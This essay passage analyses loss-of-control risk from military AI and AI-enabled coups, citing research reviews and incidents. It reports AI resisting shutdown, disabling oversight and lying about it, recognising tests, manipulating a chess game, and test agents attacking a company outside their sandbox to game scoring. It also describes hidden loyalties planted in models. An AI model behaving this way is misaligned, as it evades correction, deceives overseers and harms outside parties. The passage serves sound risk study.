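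A wrong lesson by itself leads only to mistakes. Rendall and colleagues repeat Omohundro's argument about why a rational system could also resist people. A system can't pursue its goal after people switch it off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to resist them, even if it isn't conscious and doesn't hate them. Rendall and colleagues think this could even create a security dilemma between people and a very capable system. People might want to shut it down before it grew too strong, which would give it a reason to act first.

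This argument is plausible for systems that plan towards a fixed goal, but nobody knows how closely future AI systems will fit that description. Rendall and colleagues quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be very confident either that misaligned, power-seeking AI poses a large risk to human survival or that it poses none.

The last condition is access, which depends on how important the systems connected to the AI are, what channels it can act through, and what it has permission to do. Software that answers recruits' questions about pay has very little access, while software that assigns targets to a thousand drones has a great deal. All three conditions have to hold, so an army that can't be sure of a system's tendencies can still protect itself by limiting the system's access.

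### What military use adds

A company can usually stop its own software by cutting the power or the network connection. An army's enemies will try to cut both, so the army builds its systems to keep working without them. Terminal guidance keeps steering a drone after the radio link fails, and an uncrewed submarine may have to work for weeks without contact. Backup computers and encrypted commands make it harder for an enemy to shut down a command system, but they can also delay the army's own commanders when they need to stop it quickly.

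Military planners also want to mislead their enemies. A system that helped with this would have to work out what enemy commanders believe and how to change it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists deception and the ability to infer people's beliefs among the capabilities relevant to loss of control. Training a system to deceive the enemy would give it skills it could also use on its own side, though it might never do so, just as soldiers can learn to set ambushes without becoming more likely to attack their officers.

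The closest evidence on whether bad behaviour spreads from one task to others comes from Betley and colleagues (2025). They trained a language model to write insecure code without warning the user, and it then sometimes gave hostile answers to unrelated questions. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, consider this result only suggestive, because the model may have been behaving inconsistently instead of pursuing a new goal. The experiment did not test military deception, but it gives armed forces a reason to test how a model treats its own users after training it to fool an enemy.

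Secrecy makes such testing harder. Outside researchers found many of the known flaws in commercial models because they could use the models themselves. A classified system will have fewer testers, and an officer who notices something strange may not be allowed to describe it to the people who could explain it.

Military AI systems can also control weapons. A misaligned civilian system that needed force to achieve its goals would have to hack a weapon or persuade someone to use one. A system that already commanded armed drones could use those, though it would still depend on people to refuel and rearm them.

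### Haste, and wars outside the great powers

Kempkey and colleagues ask whether deploying AI in civil wars, proxy wars and wars between smaller states makes loss of control more likely. By deployment they mean connecting AI to command, logistics and intelligence, not just to a drone. They suggest three ways these wars could increase the risk.

A government that is losing a war may deploy a powerful system before anyone has tested it properly. But even a desperate government has no reason to choose a badly aligned system if a well-aligned one is just as fast and capable.

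A long war also leaves a state with fewer officials and officers. A fragile state might give an AI system the work of people who have died or fled, along with their access to secret information and their authority to issue orders. Kempkey and colleagues think this idea is strongest for such states, but note that AI might also help a weak government keep better records and reduce corruption. The outcome would depend on whether the system helped officials supervise or replaced them.

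Problems with military AI may be harder to notice and stop during a war. Outsiders may not know what is happening, or may be unable to tell a system's fault from an enemy attack or a commander's order. Even if they work it out, there may be nobody with both the authority and the physical access to shut the system down. AI systems from different countries could also interact in ways that none of their users expected. However, satellite images and AI tools for analysing public information might make war zones easier to observe than they used to be.

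Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their paper. They estimate probabilities for their claims about terrorism but not for loss of control, because the numbers would look more precise than the evidence allows. They present loss of control as a research priority, not a finding. Their whole argument also assumes that small states and armed groups obtain very capable AI, and they are unsure whether small wars would add much to the pressure that competition between companies and large states already creates. If Michael Horowitz is right about organisational capital, many of these governments would also struggle to connect such a system to their armies.

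The idea about haste applies at least as well to a great power as to a militia. In his "AI-first" memo, Hegseth put speed ahead of avoiding "imperfect alignment", though it is unclear what he meant by that phrase. His department also had access to far more capable models than any militia.

### The evidence from current models

In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. In laboratories, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Models also regularly recognised when they were being tested. But they usually failed in basic ways or got caught, and they lost track of long tasks.

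The last of these points has quickly become dated. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it reported a length of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and said that its tests could not reliably measure anything longer. The tasks mostly involve software, and a system that can do two days of programming may still be unable to run a campaign while people try to stop it.

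*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) says that capabilities remain insufficient for loss of control, but it cites the February report for this, so it isn't independent support. It describes recent experiments as evidence about single capabilities, such as resisting shutdown, not as evidence that any current system could escape control altogether. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, makes a similar distinction between loss of control and single forbidden acts in a test. One of its examples resembles Hamilton's drone. When Bondarenko and colleagues told language models to beat a strong chess program, some models that were losing manipulated the game instead.

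Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that might lead to loss of control, including deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy oneself. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered enough of the property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. They rated six of the properties "weakly plausible". This rating grades the evidence rather than estimating probability, and it means that the evidence provides some support but has serious weaknesses.

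A study of self-preservation illustrates those weaknesses. Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models in invented crises where the model faced shutdown, and models took harmful actions to avoid it. But the scenario left harm as the only way to preserve the goal, so the models may have been solving a puzzle or playing the part the story suggested. Similar doubts apply to most studies of deception. No study in the review got the top grade for whether its results would hold in the real world.

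The two available studies on self-copying disagreed. The review leaned against models having situational awareness, which includes recognising a test, whereas the February report says that models now have it. The review covers models only up to mid-2025 and tries to separate real self-knowledge from remembered test questions. It acknowledges that a more generous reading would reverse the result. For an army, if a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the test is a poor guide to its behaviour in a war, whether the model has real self-knowledge or only remembers the questions.

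Two of the reviewers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so they had no obvious reason to grade the evidence for danger harshly. The reviewers also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured alarming results, and still found at most weak support. But they point out that researchers may never get strong evidence safely, because a realistic test of whether an AI system can escape would have to give it a real chance of escaping.

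An accident in July 2026 provided more realistic evidence. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to get reward.

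This incident is much better evidence than Hamilton's story because it happened. It's also more relevant to war than cheating at chess, because the agents' task was to attack, and they attacked something outside the limits of the test. An army that gives a system targets on one side of a border has to worry about the same kind of failure.

The incident also shows how hard it can be to work out who is responsible for an attack. This one lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its agents were probably behind it, according to its *OpenAI – Hugging Face incident technical report* (August 2026). If a military system had broken into a foreign ministry during a crisis, the ministry's government might have spent that week believing that somebody had ordered the break-in.

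Kempkey and colleagues call this a loss-of-control incident. It wasn't one by the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because OpenAI could contain the agents once it knew about them. The incident still weakens the claim that forbidden behaviour appears only when researchers write a story that invites it.

### Narrow weapons and the wish for obedience

Most weapons that choose their own targets today could not rebel. Neither Phalanx nor a drone with terminal guidance has any representation of its commander, or a plan that the commander could interrupt. They can kill their owners by mistake, but fears about misalignment give no extra reason to ban them.

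The argument is about more general systems, such as the language model in Maven or the agents that the Pentagon wants for managing battles. A commander who approves each proposal still limits what such a system can do. It can do more if he lets it send orders to drones, or if he approves proposals too quickly to read them. In the second case, commanders could lose control without any hostile plan, because nobody knew enough to overrule the software.

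A better objection is that armed forces value obedience more than almost any other organisation does. They spend years training soldiers to follow orders, and a general has nothing to gain from a weapon that might ignore him. Kempkey and colleagues say that fear of a disastrous failure could make armies prefer slower, more predictable systems. Fear of disobedience would then make restraint more attractive, as the harm from accidents does in the simple game between two states.

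A military that wants an obedient system may still be unable to check that it has one. Rendall and colleagues note that training rewards what a system does, and that many different goals can produce the same good behaviour. In an exercise, a system that has learned to follow orders may look the same as one that has learned to get high scores. The two may behave differently only when obedience and a high score conflict.

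Armed forces have also sometimes accepted weaker control to be ready sooner. The United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with coded locks in the 1960s, so that nobody could use them without authorisation. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the locks wouldn't delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, a highly disciplined organisation gave up a safeguard against unauthorised use by its own people because it was more worried about the Soviet Union.

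Rivalry could have a similar effect on AI. A general who believes that an enemy's system will act in two seconds may choose one that obeys 99 times in 100 over one that always obeys but needs 20 seconds for approval. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the system does when it disobeys. A drone that returns to base without orders does little harm, but a system that fires on a nuclear power could provoke nuclear retaliation.

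### Using an obedient force against the state

Perfect obedience would create a different danger, because the person giving the orders might want to overthrow the government. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper for the research group Forethought. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson begins with how people stage coups without AI, which makes it easier to see what AI could change.

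A general who wants to seize a capital needs colonels to pass on his orders and soldiers to block roads and surround the parliament, and any of them might refuse or warn the government. Suppose he needs 20 commanders and each has a 90 percent chance of going along. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 go along is about 12 percent. If machines that simply follow orders replace 18 of them, the chance rises to 81 percent. Real commanders don't decide independently, since they watch each other and try to end up on the winning side, so one early refusal can lead to many more among them, but not among the machines.

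In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow sent troops against Boris Yeltsin's Russian government, but officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The special forces commander testified that he had not carried out Yoon's order to drag lawmakers out, though Yoon denied giving the order. Within hours, the lawmakers voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office, it credited the quick vote partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

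Refusing an order doesn't always stop it from being carried out. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army into Beijing to enforce martial law against protesters. The Chinese government imprisoned him and found other commanders, and soldiers killed at least several hundred people. The government still had enough people who would obey, and a leader with an automated force would need fewer.

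Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three sources of danger. A head of state could openly have military AI built to obey him personally instead of the law. Someone who helps develop a system could hide a loyalty in it, so that it behaves normally until that person gives an order. Or a small group could have sole access to systems that are much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. A hidden loyalty would be especially hard to find, because testers may never give the command that reveals it. It could also spread to many parts of an army through copies of the same model.

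One proposal is for developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup and have independent experts search for hidden loyalties. Armed forces would also buy from several suppliers and make sure that no one person can direct enough military AI to seize power. Dividing control this way is probably the most useful of these measures, because it still works if one system has an undiscovered flaw. But it would make fighting harder, since commanders want all their drones to work together under one plan.

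In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, Judge Katsas objected to training machines to refuse. A coup is not a lawful use, and the Pentagon could agree with its suppliers in advance on which orders a system must reject. But during a coup, it might be unclear which orders are lawful. Yoon said the constitution gave him the power he was using, and the court did not rule against him until four months later. A system that had to judge for itself might refuse a legitimate order in a real emergency. This safeguard also requires an AI system to override its commander in some cases, which safeguards against loss of control aim to prevent.

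A practical compromise would be for the system to require approval from other people, such as a second commander and a civilian official, before using force inside the country. The system would not have to decide who was right. This would protect better against a disloyal general than against a president who had chosen both approvers.

Such a coup is probably not close. No army has enough autonomous weapons to hold a capital. Drones can kill protesters, but they can't run a ministry or make people go to work. They also need people to arm, charge and repair them, and these people could refuse, as soldiers do. A leader could not rely on machines alone until they did much of this work too.

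Plotters who used military AI to stage a coup would still have to trust the machines. By removing the officers who might have refused their orders, they would also remove the people best placed to notice that the system had stopped obeying. Such a coup could therefore make loss of control more likely, especially if the plotters had built the system in secret and in a hurry.
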